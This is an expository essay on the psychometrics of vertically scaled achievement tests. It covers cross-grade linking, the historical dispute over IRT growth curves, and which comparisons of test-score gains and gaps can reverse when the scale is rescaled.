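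If the same pupils' answers were used both to choose the questions and to test the axioms, the pass is also partly a result of the selection, because some questions will have fitted by luck. Giving the 40 questions to new pupils would fix that problem, but the questions would still cover less of the subject.

### Do questions keep their order across grades?

A vertical scale has to meet the conditions across grades, and test makers can check part of this with the questions that neighbouring grades share. If the Rasch model is true, every shared question implies the same growth, apart from sampling error. In the following invented example, the model is false. The example assumes that all pupils in a grade are equally able, to keep the arithmetic simple.

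| Shared question | Third graders correct | Fourth graders correct | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the third-grade test | 60% | 70% | 0.44 logits |
| From the fourth-grade test | 50% | 75% | 1.10 logits |

A test maker who links the grades with questions like the one from the third-grade test will report less than half as much growth as a test maker who uses questions like the other one. If the same difference occurred at every step from grade 3 to grade 7, total growth would be 1.8 logits with the first kind of question and 4.4 logits with the second.

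The fourth-grade question is also harder than the other question for third graders but easier than it for fourth graders. This reversal violates independence, so no stretching of the scale can fix it.

Unequal discrimination could produce such a reversal, and ability might still have an interval scale. A reversal caused by teaching is a bigger problem. If fourth graders spend weeks on the topic of the second question, a fourth grader may do better on it than a third grader with the same overall ability. Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when pupils of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly because they belong to different groups. No single response function, whatever its shape, can then describe the question in both grades.

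Student and colleagues used real answers from i-Ready Diagnostic, a mathematics test from Curriculum Associates. They found much more growth when the shared questions came from the upper grade than when they came from the lower grade. A mixture of the two, used to scale the same grades, gave a result in between. The researchers then checked whether the shared questions were equally difficult in both grades and how often pairs of questions swapped places in order of difficulty. The upper-grade questions appeared more vulnerable to problems with comparability, even though they tended to imply the most growth.

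Guessing is unlikely to explain why upper-grade questions showed more growth. Younger pupils guess more often on these questions because they find them harder, and guessing hides some of weaker pupils' growth when a test maker ignores it. Guessing alone should therefore have made upper-grade questions show less growth. Teaching is a better explanation, since many of these questions cover material that the younger pupils have not studied. Guessing can still bias other scales, and *Anchors aweigh* (2021) used simulated answers to study how its effect on Rasch growth estimates depends on the choice of shared questions.

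In *Making Sense of Common Test Items That Do Not Get Easier Over Time*, Briggs and Dadey (2015) discuss the opposite problem, in which older pupils do no better than younger ones on shared questions. If 60% of third graders and 58% of fourth graders answer a question correctly, pupils appear to have lost ground over the year. They may have stopped practising the skill, but a test maker who drops every such question will raise the estimate of growth.

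The mixture of questions is a compromise, and nothing in the model makes it correct. If half the shared questions overstate growth and half understate it by the same amount, the errors cancel, but a test maker would need to know the true growth to be sure that they do.

A newer approach lets the properties of shared questions change from grade to grade. *Vertical Scaling with Moderated Nonlinear Factor Analysis* compares such a model with the usual methods on simulated and synthetic data. The estimates of growth were practically identical when the questions behaved the same way in every grade, and differed meaningfully when they did not. The model can help find questions that change relative to the others, but it can't detect a change that all of them share. If every shared question became 0.3 logits easier for fourth graders because of how their teachers prepared them, the answers would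 look the same as if the fourth graders were 0.3 logits more able. The analyst therefore has to use information from outside the data to decide which questions to treat as unchanged.

Decades earlier, Schulz (1988) warned in *Vertical Equating and Item Selection* that if no question is suitable for linking grades, removing a few noisy ones should not reassure researchers much. He still thought it was too soon to give up on vertical scales, because researchers have to build them before they can find out how linear the scales are.

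## Can the shape of growth across grades show which scale is right?

Most people who use test scores never see the answers to individual questions, so they cannot check the cancellation conditions. They do see the average score in each grade, and many have judged vertical scales by whether the growth looks believable. Psychometricians began arguing about this in 1984 and continued for more than a decade, after a widely used American test seemed to show that over half of children's progress in arithmetic from first to twelfth grade happened in a single year.

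### The growth curves that started the dispute

The test was the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, which CTB/McGraw-Hill first scored with IRT in 1981. Ballou reproduces results that Wendy Yen published in 1986 for the sample of pupils used to set the norms. Here are eight of the twelve grades, with each gain measured from the grade before and the spread given as a standard deviation:

| Grade | Reading average | Reading gain | Reading spread | Computation average | Computation gain | Computation spread |
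|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 488 | – | 85 | 390 | – | 158 |
| 2 | 579 | 91 | 78 | 576 | 186 | 77 |
| 3 | 622 | 43 | 65 | 643 | 67 | 44 |
| 4 | 652 | 30 | 60 | 676 | 33 | 35 |
| 6 | 697 | 19 | 59 | 713 | 14 | 20 |
| 8 | 724 | 13 | 54 | 728 | 7 | 23 |
| 10 | 758 | 17 | 52 | 739 | 3 | 16 |
| 12 | 773 | 5 | 55 | 741 | 0 | 20 |

The average twelfth grader was 351 points ahead of the average first grader in mathematics computation, and 186 of those points came between first and second grade. The spread of scores fell from 158 points to 20 across the grades. Psychometricians call this narrowing scale shrinkage, and some blame part of it on measurement error, tests that were too easy or too hard, and scoring software.

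When the spread of scores shrinks from one grade to the next, weak pupils gain more points than strong ones. If one pupil stays a standard deviation below average and another stays a standard deviation above, the weaker pupil's computation score rises 267 points between first and second grade, from 232 to 499, while the stronger pupil's rises 105 points, from 548 to 653.

The slowdown was milder on the publisher's next series, Terra Nova. In Mississippi in 2001, the average gain in mathematics was 47 points between second and third grade and 17 between seventh and eighth. The decline was uneven. In New Mexico in 2003, the mathematics gain was 19 points between fifth and sixth grade, 5.5 between sixth and seventh, and 16.5 between seventh and eighth. These jumps probably reflect differences between the tests for each grade more than changes in how fast children learn.

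NWEA's adaptive test avoids that problem because it draws its questions for all grades from one large bank. In autumn 2005, the average gain in reading was 14.7 points between second and third grade. It then fell with each grade, to 9.5, 6.9, 4.8, 4.0, 3.6 and 1.9 points, the last being the gain between eighth and ninth grade. NWEA's point is a tenth of a logit, so a gain of 14.7 points multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by about 4.4, and a gain of 1.9 points multiplies them by about 1.2. Gains in mathematics fell similarly, from 14.0 points to 2.4.

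On this test, the spread stayed at about 15 points in reading and grew from 11.8 to 17.4 in mathematics. IRT therefore does not always produce the sharp drop in spread seen on the 1981 test, but average growth slows on all three tests.

### Why grade equivalents show something else

Many schools reported grade equivalents instead. A pupil with a grade equivalent of 5 has done as well on the test as the typical fifth grader. By definition, the typical pupil gains exactly one unit a year, so the scale cannot show growth slowing down.

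The spread of pupils' scores usually widens with age when the scores are expressed as grade equivalents. NWEA's reading averages show why. A third grader one standard deviation below average scores about 175, which is close to the second-grade average, so this pupil is about a year behind. An eighth grader one standard deviation below average scores about 204, which is between the fourth- and fifth-grade averages, so this pupil is more than three years behind. Both are about 15 points below their grade's average, but 15 points takes much longer to gain in the upper grades.

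Schulz and Nicewander (1997), in *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth*, worked through this effect mathematically. They assumed that the average ability θ rises more slowly in each grade, roughly as on real tests, and that its spread is always 1. They then converted abilities to grade equivalents, G, with a curve fitted to the typical pupil in each grade:

G = 0.57 + 0.5θ + 0.08θ²

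The curve gets steeper as θ rises. One unit of ability corresponds to about 0.7 grades near the first-grade average and about 2 grades near the twelfth-grade average. The spread of grade equivalents therefore rose from 0.68 to 2.0, although the spread of ability did not change.

Older scales built with Thurstone's method, which assumes that ability in each grade follows a bell curve, generally fall between these two patterns:

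| Type of scale | Average growth in higher grades | Spread within a grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grade equivalents | Constant by definition | Widens |
| Thurstone | Slows | Usually widens |
| IRT | Slows | Often constant or shrinking, sometimes widening |

Part of the pattern does not depend on the scale. If NWEA's scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen third grader has about a 74% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen second grader in reading, while a ninth grader has only about a 54% chance of outscoring an eighth grader. These chances depend only on the order of the scores, so they stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order.

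A year of growth therefore becomes smaller compared with the differences among pupils of the same age. Stretching the top of the scale doesn't change this, because it enlarges the gains and the spread there by roughly the same factor. A scale that shows steady growth from second to ninth grade must also show the spread widening a great deal, while growth slows down on a scale that keeps the spread constant.

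### Hoover, Yen and Clemans

H. D. Hoover, a co-author of the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, started the dispute in 1984 with an article that called grade equivalents the most appropriate scores for measuring development in elementary schools. Moses cites him for the objection that claims of equal intervals are inconsistent with growth rates that differ between lower and higher grades, or between weaker and stronger pupils. George Burket replied the same year, and Yen later joined him. Burket and Yen worked for CTB/McGraw-Hill, whose tests competed with Hoover's, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

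In 1988 the argument turned to low-achieving children. S. E. Phillips and H. F. Clarizio criticised the use of standard scores, such as those from IRT scales, in testing individual pupils. Yen answered that expectations of growth must be realistic, and Phillips and Clarizio replied in "Conflicting Growth Expectations Cannot Both Be Real". On the 1981 scale, a weak pupil has to gain more points than a strong one just to keep the same rank. On grade equivalents, the strong pupil has to gain more. In Schulz and Nicewander's model, a pupil who stays one standard deviation below average gains about 4.6 grades between third and eighth grade, while one who stays one standard deviation above gains about 5.9.

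But both expectations can be correct. A weak pupil can catch up in points while falling further behind in years of typical progress, because points and years measure different things. The two expectations conflict only if both scales are supposed to measure the amount learned.

Clemans (1993), in *Item Response Theory, Vertical Scaling, and Something's Awry*, objected mainly to the shrinking spread. He argued that children who know almost nothing about a subject can differ only a little, and that the differences should grow because children learn at different rates. The IRT scale for the reading tests he examined had its greatest spread in first grade. In earlier editions, which the publisher had scaled with Thurstone's method, the spread increased across grades.

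He also compared the two methods on the weights of children aged 6 to 17, for which the right answer was known. Thurstone's method reproduced the weights more accurately. IRT improved when he included perfect scores and chose questions that covered the whole range of difficulty, but it was still less accurate.

Weight is a sensible test case because kilograms have equal intervals. But the simulation also needs a rule that turns a child's weight into right and wrong answers, and that rule affects which method performs better. If the odds of a right answer were proportional to the child's weight, the Rasch model would recover the logarithm of weight, on which 5 extra kilograms count for less in a heavy child than in a light one. The spread among older children would then look too narrow, even though the model had worked as intended.

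In *Response to Clemans*, Yen, Burket and Fitzpatrick (1995) called the simulation unrealistic and biased against IRT, and said Clemans had ignored more realistic simulations in which IRT was accurate. They also thought his common-sense judgements overlooked basic facts about measuring achievement, and that his concerns were irrelevant to the vast majority of uses of such tests.

In *Reply to Yen, Burket, and Fitzpatrick*, Clemans (1995) understood his critics to believe that learning makes pupils more alike. To refute this, he used his critics' published results for pupils who took the same test form at the beginning and end of a school year. The spread of scores increased in 67 of 77 comparisons.

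This is the best evidence in the exchange, because using the same form twice removes any error from linking one test to another. If the spread widens during most school years but narrows from grade to grade, the narrowing must happen over the summer or come from the change of test, and the change of test is a likely cause. The count is weaker evidence that knowledge itself spreads out, because the spread on a single form also depends on how well its questions suit the pupils. Schulz and Nicewander point out that a test maker can produce almost any trend in the number of correct answers by choosing the right questions.

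Later results did not support a general rule that the spread grows or shrinks across grades. Schulz and Nicewander cite an analysis of the national mathematics assessment in which the spread grew from fourth to eighth grade and shrank from eighth to twelfth. On a vocabulary test for grades 9 to 12, the spread grew whether researchers used the Rasch model, the three-parameter model or Thurstone's method.

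### Sixteen states

The slowdown has held up better than the shrinking spread. Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, collected results from 16 states that had vertical scales in 2007–08. They divided each gain by the standard deviation of scores in the two grades, so that they could compare states with different units. These are the average gains:

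| | Grades 3 to 4 | Grades 4 to 5 | Grades 5 to 6 | Grades 6 to 7 | Grades 7 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Mathematics | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The trend was downward in 15 of the 16 states in reading and in 14 in mathematics. Including Wyoming exaggerates the first drop in reading, because its pupils apparently gained 1.29 standard deviations between third and fourth grade and then lost 0.20 the next year. Without Wyoming, the first two reading averages are 0.50 and 0.38. The published mathematics figures for Wisconsin and West Virginia are identical to three decimal places, which must be a copying error, but leaving out either state hardly changes the averages.

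The spread of scores changed little across grades. It tended to narrow in 9 states in reading and only 5 in mathematics, and the average decline was about 8% of the third-grade spread. None of the declines came close to the sharp drop on the 1981 test.

Three states tested pupils in the autumn, so their gains between third and fourth grade mostly reflect learning in third grade. In mathematics their gains started higher, at about 0.74 instead of 0.47, and then fell faster. This is a small sample, but the pattern fits the older tests, on which growth slowed most in the earliest grades.

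The states reported very different amounts of growth. Between seventh and eighth grade, reading scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations in Arizona and 0.59 in New Mexico. Whether a state used the Rasch or the three-parameter model explained very little of this variation. Dadey and Briggs suspect that the choice of linking questions matters more, but most states did not document how they chose them. Such choices can affect the amount of growth without removing the slowdown. Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, built eight scales from the same Colorado reading results, and growth slowed on all of them.

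So the slowdown appears regularly in American test results, at least when we measure growth against the spread of scores. This does not show that the intervals are equal, because the scales could all share the same distortion. The tests have similar content, and nearly all the scales come from logistic models.

### Could the slowdown be real?

Schulz and Nicewander compared achievement with height, which has an uncontroversial scale. They used measurements of 160 boys taken around each birthday:

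| Age | Average height (cm) | Spread (cm) | Spread in age equivalents (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.4 | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 139.8 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 164.7 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| 18 | 178.1 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

Centimetres are equal units, and in centimetres the boys' growth slowed with age. The average boy gained 7.4 centimetres between 13 and 14 but only 1.0 between 17 and 18. The boys also became more alike in height between 14 and 18, because late developers caught up. Over the same years, their spread more than doubled when height was expressed as an age equivalent, the age at which a boy's height would be typical. A correct scale can therefore show both slowing growth and a shrinking spread, so neither pattern is by itself evidence that a scale is wrong.

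The same could be true of achievement. Schulz and Nicewander suggest that reading scores may vary most in the early grades because some parents teach their children to read two or three years before school would, and the other children then catch up. They expected less of this in mathematics, which fewer parents teach at home. NWEA's results fit this suggestion, since the spread of scores stayed level in reading and grew in mathematics. But in the 1981 results the spread shrank far more in computation than in reading, which doesn't fit.

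The shape of growth also depends on what the test covers. On the 1981 scale, the average computation score did not rise between eleventh and twelfth grade. No sensible respacing of the scale would turn that into substantial growth, but the result is plausible because few schools still teach arithmetic to pupils of that age. A pupil who spent the year on trigonometry may have learned a great deal of mathematics that a computation test does not cover.

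### Judging a scale by its growth curve

Anyone who rejects a scale because its growth curve looks wrong must already have some idea of the right curve, and much of that idea came from other scales. Schulz and Nicewander trace the belief that children's abilities spread out with age to Binet's intelligence tests in the early 1900s, which scored children by age. An age-based scale shows a widening spread whenever typical growth slows on the scale we compare it with. Anyone who uses this belief to reject IRT scales is in effect assuming that the age-based scale was right.

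The same problem arises when test makers adjust a scale to match their expectations. In two of the 16 states that Dadey and Briggs studied, linking the tests produced a lower average in one grade than in the grade below. The states and their contractors raised the upper grade's scores so that the averages followed a smooth curve. In their leading textbook, Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan allow such changes if they reflect the expected pattern of growth. The original result may have been an error, but nobody can cite the smoothed curve as evidence about how children learn. Dadey and Briggs point out that if such changes are legitimate, a state could engineer any pattern of growth it wanted.

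Schulz argued in 1990 that a scale for studying growth must not assume the shape of that growth. This is a good reason not to use grade equivalents to find out whether learning slows down. An IRT scale can show many shapes of growth, but the one it shows may still be wrong, so Schulz's argument is not a reason to trust it.

We can check that centimetres are equal by laying rods end to end, without measuring any children, so when boys' heights level off, we can conclude that the boys have stopped growing. Vertical scales have much weaker independent support, because few researchers have tested the cancellation conditions and at least one reading assessment did poorly. A surprising growth curve on a vertical scale is therefore more likely to come from a fault in the scale.

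Ballou's argument from plausibility concerns what people mean by achievement. He argues that even if the answers have the structure required for equal intervals, anyone who accepts NWEA's scale must also accept that reading ability varies no more among high-school pupils than among second graders. He thinks most people would balk at that conclusion. He calls the dispute "at base a dispute about how to use words", and suspects that IRT compresses the top of the scale compared with the ordinary meaning of achievement.

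He cited his survey of colleagues and students as support. The average second grader in 2005 could answer slightly more than half of the easy mathematics questions, and the average ninth grader slightly less than half of the hard ones. Most respondents who saw a difference thought the hard set would take more learning to master, which favours a scale with wider spacing at the top. But they judged only a handful of questions from each level.

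I think the argument from plausibility works against the claim that points measure amounts of learning, but not against the claim that equal steps offset equal differences in difficulty. The second claim has to be tested against pupils' answers, and opinions about how much ninth graders learn can't refute it. The first claim has to agree with other evidence of learning. If ninth graders needed as many hours of teaching as third graders to make their year's progress, and what they learned was just as useful later, it would be hard to accept a scale that showed them learning about an eighth as much.

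The other evidence is more mixed. Schools spend less time teaching reading itself in the higher grades, so we should expect growth to slow somewhat, but no study described here measures by how much. The growth curves give us enough reason to doubt NWEA's comparison with a ruler, but they don't show how far to stretch the scale to correct it.

A mistake in the spacing would also affect comparisons within a single grade. Gains on NWEA's test were already falling between third and fourth grade. Ballou points out that if third graders are really learning as much as second graders and the scale has compressed their progress, it also understates the gains of the strongest pupils in every class, because their scores are in the compressed part of the scale.

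## Which conclusions reverse when the scale is stretched?

Some comparisons of test scores give the same result under every increasing transformation of the scale, so we can rely on them without settling whether its intervals are equal. Other comparisons can reverse, and simple algebra is enough to tell the two kinds apart.

### Comparing two gains

Suppose Nora's score rises from 180 to 200 and Omar's rises from 185 to 195. Nora's gain covers all of Omar's, plus the intervals from 180 to 185 and from 195 to 200. Any increasing transformation of the scale keeps those two intervals positive, so Nora's gain remains larger.

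Now suppose Omar goes from 190 to 205 instead. Both pupils cover the range from 190 to 200, so Nora gains more only if her step from 180 to 190 is larger than Omar's step from 200 to 205. We can't determine that from the order of the scores. If we count every point above 200 three times, Omar gains 25 points and Nora still gains 20.

So the larger of two gains is sure to stay larger only if its score range contains the other's. The National Research Council's *Getting Value Out of Value-Added* (2010), a workshop report on judging schools and teachers by test scores, gives two examples of safe comparisons. One is between schools whose pupils start alike but finish with different scores, and the other is between schools whose pupils start with different scores but finish alike.

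### Comparing two averages

Three pupils in one class score 12, 20 and 31, and three in another score 10, 19 and 30. The first class is ahead at every rank, so it has the higher average however the scale is stretched. If the best pupil in the second class scores 33 instead of 30, the first class still has the higher average, 21.0 against 20.7. But squaring the scores puts the second class ahead, with an average of 517 against 502.

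One group has the higher average under every increasing transformation of the scale only if its scores are at least as high as the other group's at every percentile. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, means that for any cut-off, the leading group has at least as large a share of its pupils above it.

To see why, we can divide the scale into small steps. Each step adds to a group's average its length multiplied by the share of the group's pupils who score above it. If one group has the larger share at every step, its average is higher however long the steps are. But if the other group has the larger share at even one step, we can stretch that step enough to put the other group ahead. Bruce Spencer made this point about test scores in 1983, as Bond and Lang (2013) acknowledge in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*.

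The rule guarantees only the direction of the difference, so a group that leads on every scale may lead by a lot on one and by almost nothing on another.

### Comparing a gap at two times

The gap between two groups' averages is also a sum over the steps of the scale, with each step adding its length multiplied by the difference between the shares of each group scoring above it. The gap therefore narrows on every scale only if the difference in shares doesn't grow at any cut-off.

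Stretching the scale sometimes changes the conclusion about whether an achievement gap has narrowed. In *The Income-Achievement Gap and Adult Outcome Inequality*, Nielsen (2015) compared American teenagers in national surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. The usual methods, which assume equal intervals, suggested that the gap between pupils from rich and poor families had not changed. But in an earlier version of the paper, Nielsen showed that the reading gap narrowed on any scale that gives more weight to higher scores.

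The rule helps much less when we follow children as they learn. Bond and Lang give an example with four children and three skills that children learn in a fixed order, such as reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading. At first, one Black child has no skills and the other has two, while one white child has one and the other has two. A year later, each child has learned one more skill. The table shows three ways to score the skills.

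| Scale | No skills | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Gap at first | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long first step | 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Long second step | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The initial gap is half the distance between no skills and one skill, and the later gap is half the distance between one skill and two. The gap has therefore grown only if learning to recognise letters, the second skill, is a bigger step than learning to recite the alphabet, the first. When both groups move up the scale, the gap between them lies on a different part of the scale each year, so the spacing of the scale affects whether the gap appears to widen.

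### Comparing speeds at the same score

A smooth transformation preserves one more comparison. If a pupil's score is x and is rising at a speed of v points a year, the transformed score h(x) is rising at a speed of:

h′(x) × v

Here h′(x) is the slope of the transformation at x, or how much it stretches the scale there. If two pupils are both at x, the transformation multiplies their speeds by the same slope, so the ratio of their speeds stays the same, provided that the slope isn't zero.

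Suppose two pupils both score 30, and one is gaining 6 points a year and the other 3. Squaring the scores multiplies each pupil's rate of gain by twice their current score, which is 60 here, so the rates become 360 and 180. The first pupil is still learning twice as fast as the second. But a third pupil who scores 60 and is gaining 3 points a year has their rate multiplied by 120, which also gives 360. The first pupil is therefore learning twice as fast as the third on the original scale, but at the same rate on the squared scale.

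The ratio is exact only for speeds at a single moment. Over a full year, the first pupil goes from 30 to 36 and the second from 30 to 33. Their gains in squared scores are 396 and 189, a ratio of 2.1 instead of 2.

We can therefore say that this year's pupils are learning 20% faster than last year's pupils were at the same score. The same kind of comparison can't show that one pupil's learning has sped up, because that pupil's score last year was lower, on a different part of the scale.

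### Ballou's respaced mathematics test

These rules show which comparisons could reverse, but not how often real ones do. Ballou tried a new spacing on the mathematics scores of 98,760 pupils in grades 2 to 8, from part of a southern American state in 2005–06. On the test makers' original scale, built with the Rasch model, the median pupil's gains shrank from grade to grade.

Ballou looked for a scale on which the median pupil would gain the same amount every year. He kept the second-grade median, replaced the later medians with an evenly spaced series, and fitted a quadratic curve from the old scores to the new ones. The curve brought each yearly median gain within half a point of the intended amount, and it looked only slightly bent.

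He then calculated how many points a pupil has to gain to stay at the same percentile in the next grade. The table gives this gain at the 90th percentile divided by the gain at the 10th. The last column divides the second ratio by the first, to show how much more the new scale stretched gains at the 90th percentile than at the 10th.

| Grades | Original scale | New scale | Extra stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
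| 2 to 3 | 0.95 | 7.90 | 8.3 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.34 | 3.95 | 2.9 |
| 4 to 5 | 1.23 | 2.87 | 2.3 |
| 5 to 6 | 2.24 | 4.91 | 2.2 |
| 6 to 7 | 1.62 | 3.50 | 2.2 |
| 7 to 8 | 1.13 | 2.35 | 2.1 |

Between second and third grade, strong pupils gained slightly less than weak ones on the original scale but almost eight times as much on the new one. A teacher with many strong pupils would look far better on the new scale.

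The figure of 7.90 is less convincing than the rest of the table. Ballou judged the curve by the median pupils, but weak second and third graders probably scored below all of the medians he used to fit it. On NWEA's test, for comparison, a pupil at the 10th percentile would go from about 164 to 178 between these grades, while the second-grade average is 179. Below those medians, only the quadratic formula determined the spacing, and it compressed the scale heavily. In the other grades the extra stretch was between 2 and 3, which is still enough to change a 13% advantage for strong pupils between seventh and eighth grade into growth more than twice as large.

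### Does the Black-white gap grow in the early grades?

In the 2000s, the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported that the gap in reading scores between Black and white children in the United States was modest at the start of kindergarten and then widened sharply. This suggested that something about schooling might be responsible. Bond and Lang tested whether the finding depended on the spacing of the scores.

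Bond and Lang used two national surveys. One followed 11,414 children who entered kindergarten in 1998. The other provided reading scores for about 2,800 children in each grade, whose mothers were in an older survey. Bond and Lang measured the gap in standard deviations of the scores in each grade. They then used a computer to search through flexible curves that kept the scores in order, looking for the scales on which the gap grew least and most. They also looked for the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones.

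| Scale | Larger survey, kindergarten | Larger survey, third grade | Smaller survey, kindergarten | Smaller survey, third grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Best prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

White children had the higher average in every cell, though the smallest third-grade gap was not distinguishable from zero. The change in the gap was much less stable. In the larger survey, the gap grew by between 0.05 and 0.64 standard deviations. In the smaller one, the change ranged from a decrease of 0.18 to an increase of 0.58.

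The first two searches were designed to find extremes, so they show what is possible, not what is likely. The scale that predicts best is a fairer test, because Bond and Lang chose it without looking at the gap. It reversed the result in the smaller survey, but the evidence for it is weak. It raised the correlation between an early vocabulary test and the kindergarten reading test only from 0.32 to 0.35, in a sample of 651 children. Also, about 18% of the third graders scored above the highest kindergarten score, and the kindergarten results could not be used to set that part of the scale. In the larger survey, the correlation between kindergarten and third grade rose from 0.54 to 0.62, and the gap still grew by 0.26.

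Bond and Lang also separated the children's ranks from the spacing of their scores by keeping the spacing of the first kindergarten test and changing only the ranks. The gap was then 0.40 at the start of kindergarten, 0.44 at the end of first grade and 0.62 in third grade. Black children therefore lost ground in rank between first and third grade, though the test's content also changed in that period. Most of the gap's apparent growth before the end of first grade came from the spacing.

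Bond and Lang also found a result that barely depended on the scale. After they adjusted for a few family characteristics, such as parents' socioeconomic status and the number of children's books at home, Black children started kindergarten slightly ahead on all four scales, by 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations.

### How far would the true scale have to be from the published one?

Nielsen (2015), in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, asked how wrong a scale would have to be to reverse a finding. He put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumed that the true score was never more than a distance k from the published one. With k = 0.1, for example, a published score of 0.50 could correspond to a true score anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60, as long as the pupils stayed in the same order. For each finding, he then worked out which scale within that limit would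 weaken it most.

The data came from four national surveys of American pupils, and he used those aged 15 to 17. The surveys formed two pairs whose tests could go on a common scale. One pair began in 1979 and 1997, and the other provided scores from 1990 and 2002. These are the smallest values of k that could reverse some of the findings:

| Finding | Smallest k that reverses it |
|---|---|
| White pupils ahead in mathematics, 1990 | 0.34 |
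| White pupils ahead in mathematics, 2002 | None |
| Richer pupils ahead in mathematics, 1990 and 2002 | None |
| Change in the Black-white mathematics gap, 1990 to 2002 | 0.29 |
| Change in the income gap in mathematics, 1990 to 2002 | 0.10 |
| Change in the income gap in reading, 1990 to 2002 | 0.04 |

The gaps at a single time were hard to reverse, and often no increasing transformation could reverse them, because one group was ahead at every percentile. Most of the changes in the gaps were much easier to reverse. An error of 0.04 is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, or about two and a half months of typical progress in primary school, on figures that Nielsen cites.

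These results fit the rules. A gap at one time compares two groups on the same part of the scale, and the groups usually keep their order throughout. A change in the gap is a difference between two differences, and it is often small. The income gap in reading had changed so little that a slight respacing of the scale reversed the direction of the change.

### Ratings of teachers and schools

Value-added models estimate how much a school or teacher contributes to pupils' scores, usually by comparing them with pupils who had similar earlier scores. If every teacher had the same mix of pupils, stretching the scale would affect all the teachers' ratings in much the same way. Stretching is more likely to distort the ratings when some teachers have mostly strong pupils and others mostly weak ones.

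Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling to the Creation of a Vertical Score Scale*, compared value-added estimates for schools across the eight scales they had built from Colorado test results. The choice of scale hardly changed the order of the schools, but it did change the precision of the estimates. According to the National Research Council, an earlier version of the study found that the number of schools that could reliably be called effective or ineffective depended somewhat on the scale. The eight scales reflect choices of IRT model and linking method that test makers face, but they do not include the more drastic respacings that critics of equal intervals have in mind.

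Derek Briggs and Damian Betebenner tried some of those transformations in 2009. Castellano and Ho report in *Practical Differences among Aggregate-Level Conditional Status Metrics* that Briggs and Betebenner transformed scores to produce steady or changing growth and constant or widening spread, and also tried an exponential transformation. Briggs and Betebenner compared median student growth percentiles with the results from a value-added model that follows pupils over several years.

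The median growth percentiles were almost perfectly correlated across all the scales. The value-added estimates correlated above 0.9 between most of the scales, but only at about 0.3 to 0.6 between the exponential scale and the others. If the estimates follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.9 means that a school in the top half on one scale has about an 86% chance of being in the top half on the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 67%, compared with 50% if the two scales were unrelated.

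A high correlation can also hide changes that matter to individual teachers. Soland (2017), in *Is teacher value added a matter of scale?*, applied what he called extremely mild transformations and estimated teachers' value added again. The order of the teachers did not change radically, but a teacher's odds of being labelled high- or low-performing could change by a factor of 5, enough to raise a 5% chance to about 21%. This can happen because the labels depend on a cut-off, and a teacher close to it can cross it by moving only a few places.

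Gilbert, Soland and Domingue (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions*, found larger changes. They took 18 sets of test answers from education experiments in several countries and scored each in ten ways, from the share of correct answers to several IRT models. On average, a teacher's or school's percentile rank varied by more than 20 points across the ten methods, and over half fell in different quartiles depending on the method.

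Stretching the scale explains only part of this, because stretching cannot change the order of pupils. The two- and three-parameter models can change it, since they give some questions more weight than others, and two pupils with the same number of correct answers can get different scores. Other methods pull uncertain scores towards the average. The results that differed most came from analysing the tests from before and after the teaching together in one model. We therefore cannot tell from the study how much the ratings depend on equal intervals alone.

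The summary figures also overstate how much two methods typically disagree. Each range runs from a school's best rank to its worst across ten methods, so a single unusual method can widen it. One data set had only 20 classes, so moving one place changes a percentile rank by about 5 points, and the average range of 16.6 points is roughly three places.

### Are only mild transformations plausible?

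Many researchers accept that their scales may be imperfect but doubt that this matters much. Ballou mentions a saying that statistics hold up under all but the most grotesque transformations. Nielsen gives an example in its favour. If three students score 1000, 1500 and 1510 on the SAT, the American college admission test, it is plausible that the second student is closer to the third than to the first. Keeping only the order of the scores would discard that information.

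The evidence supports this reply for comparisons at a single time, where differences between large groups of pupils rarely reversed and the order of schools was fairly stable. It supports the reply much less for claims about change. The psychologist Robert Thorndike drew the same distinction in 1966, in a passage that Bond and Lang quote. He thought unequal intervals usually did little harm in rough studies of how variables are related, but were "a good deal more critical" for something as fragile as a change score.

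The reply also needs a definition of "mild", and the obvious ones can mislead. For example, requiring a high correlation between the old and new scores still allows the relative sizes of gains to change a lot. Scores spread evenly between 100 and 200 have a correlation of 0.996 with their squares, but squaring makes a gain from 190 to 200 count for 1.9 times as much as a gain from 100 to 110.

Another definition limits how far any score can move, as Nielsen does with k. Suppose no score on a 100-point scale may move by more than 4 points, and a pupil goes from 50 to 58. The true scores could be 54 both times, meaning the pupil learned nothing, or 46 and 62, which would double the gain. A small limit on the scores therefore allows large errors in the gains. Some of Nielsen's worst cases arise this way, since his most damaging scales have flat stretches and sudden jumps.

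For comparing gains, it is more useful to look at how much more a transformation stretches one part of the scale than another. On NWEA's reading test, the average pupil gained 4.0 points between sixth and seventh grade and 3.6 between seventh and eighth. A transformation that stretched the second range only 1.1 times as much as the first would make these gains equal. The order is much harder to reverse for the gains of 14.7 points between second and third grade and 1.9 between eighth and ninth, because a transformation would have to stretch the later range more than 7.7 times as much as the earlier one.

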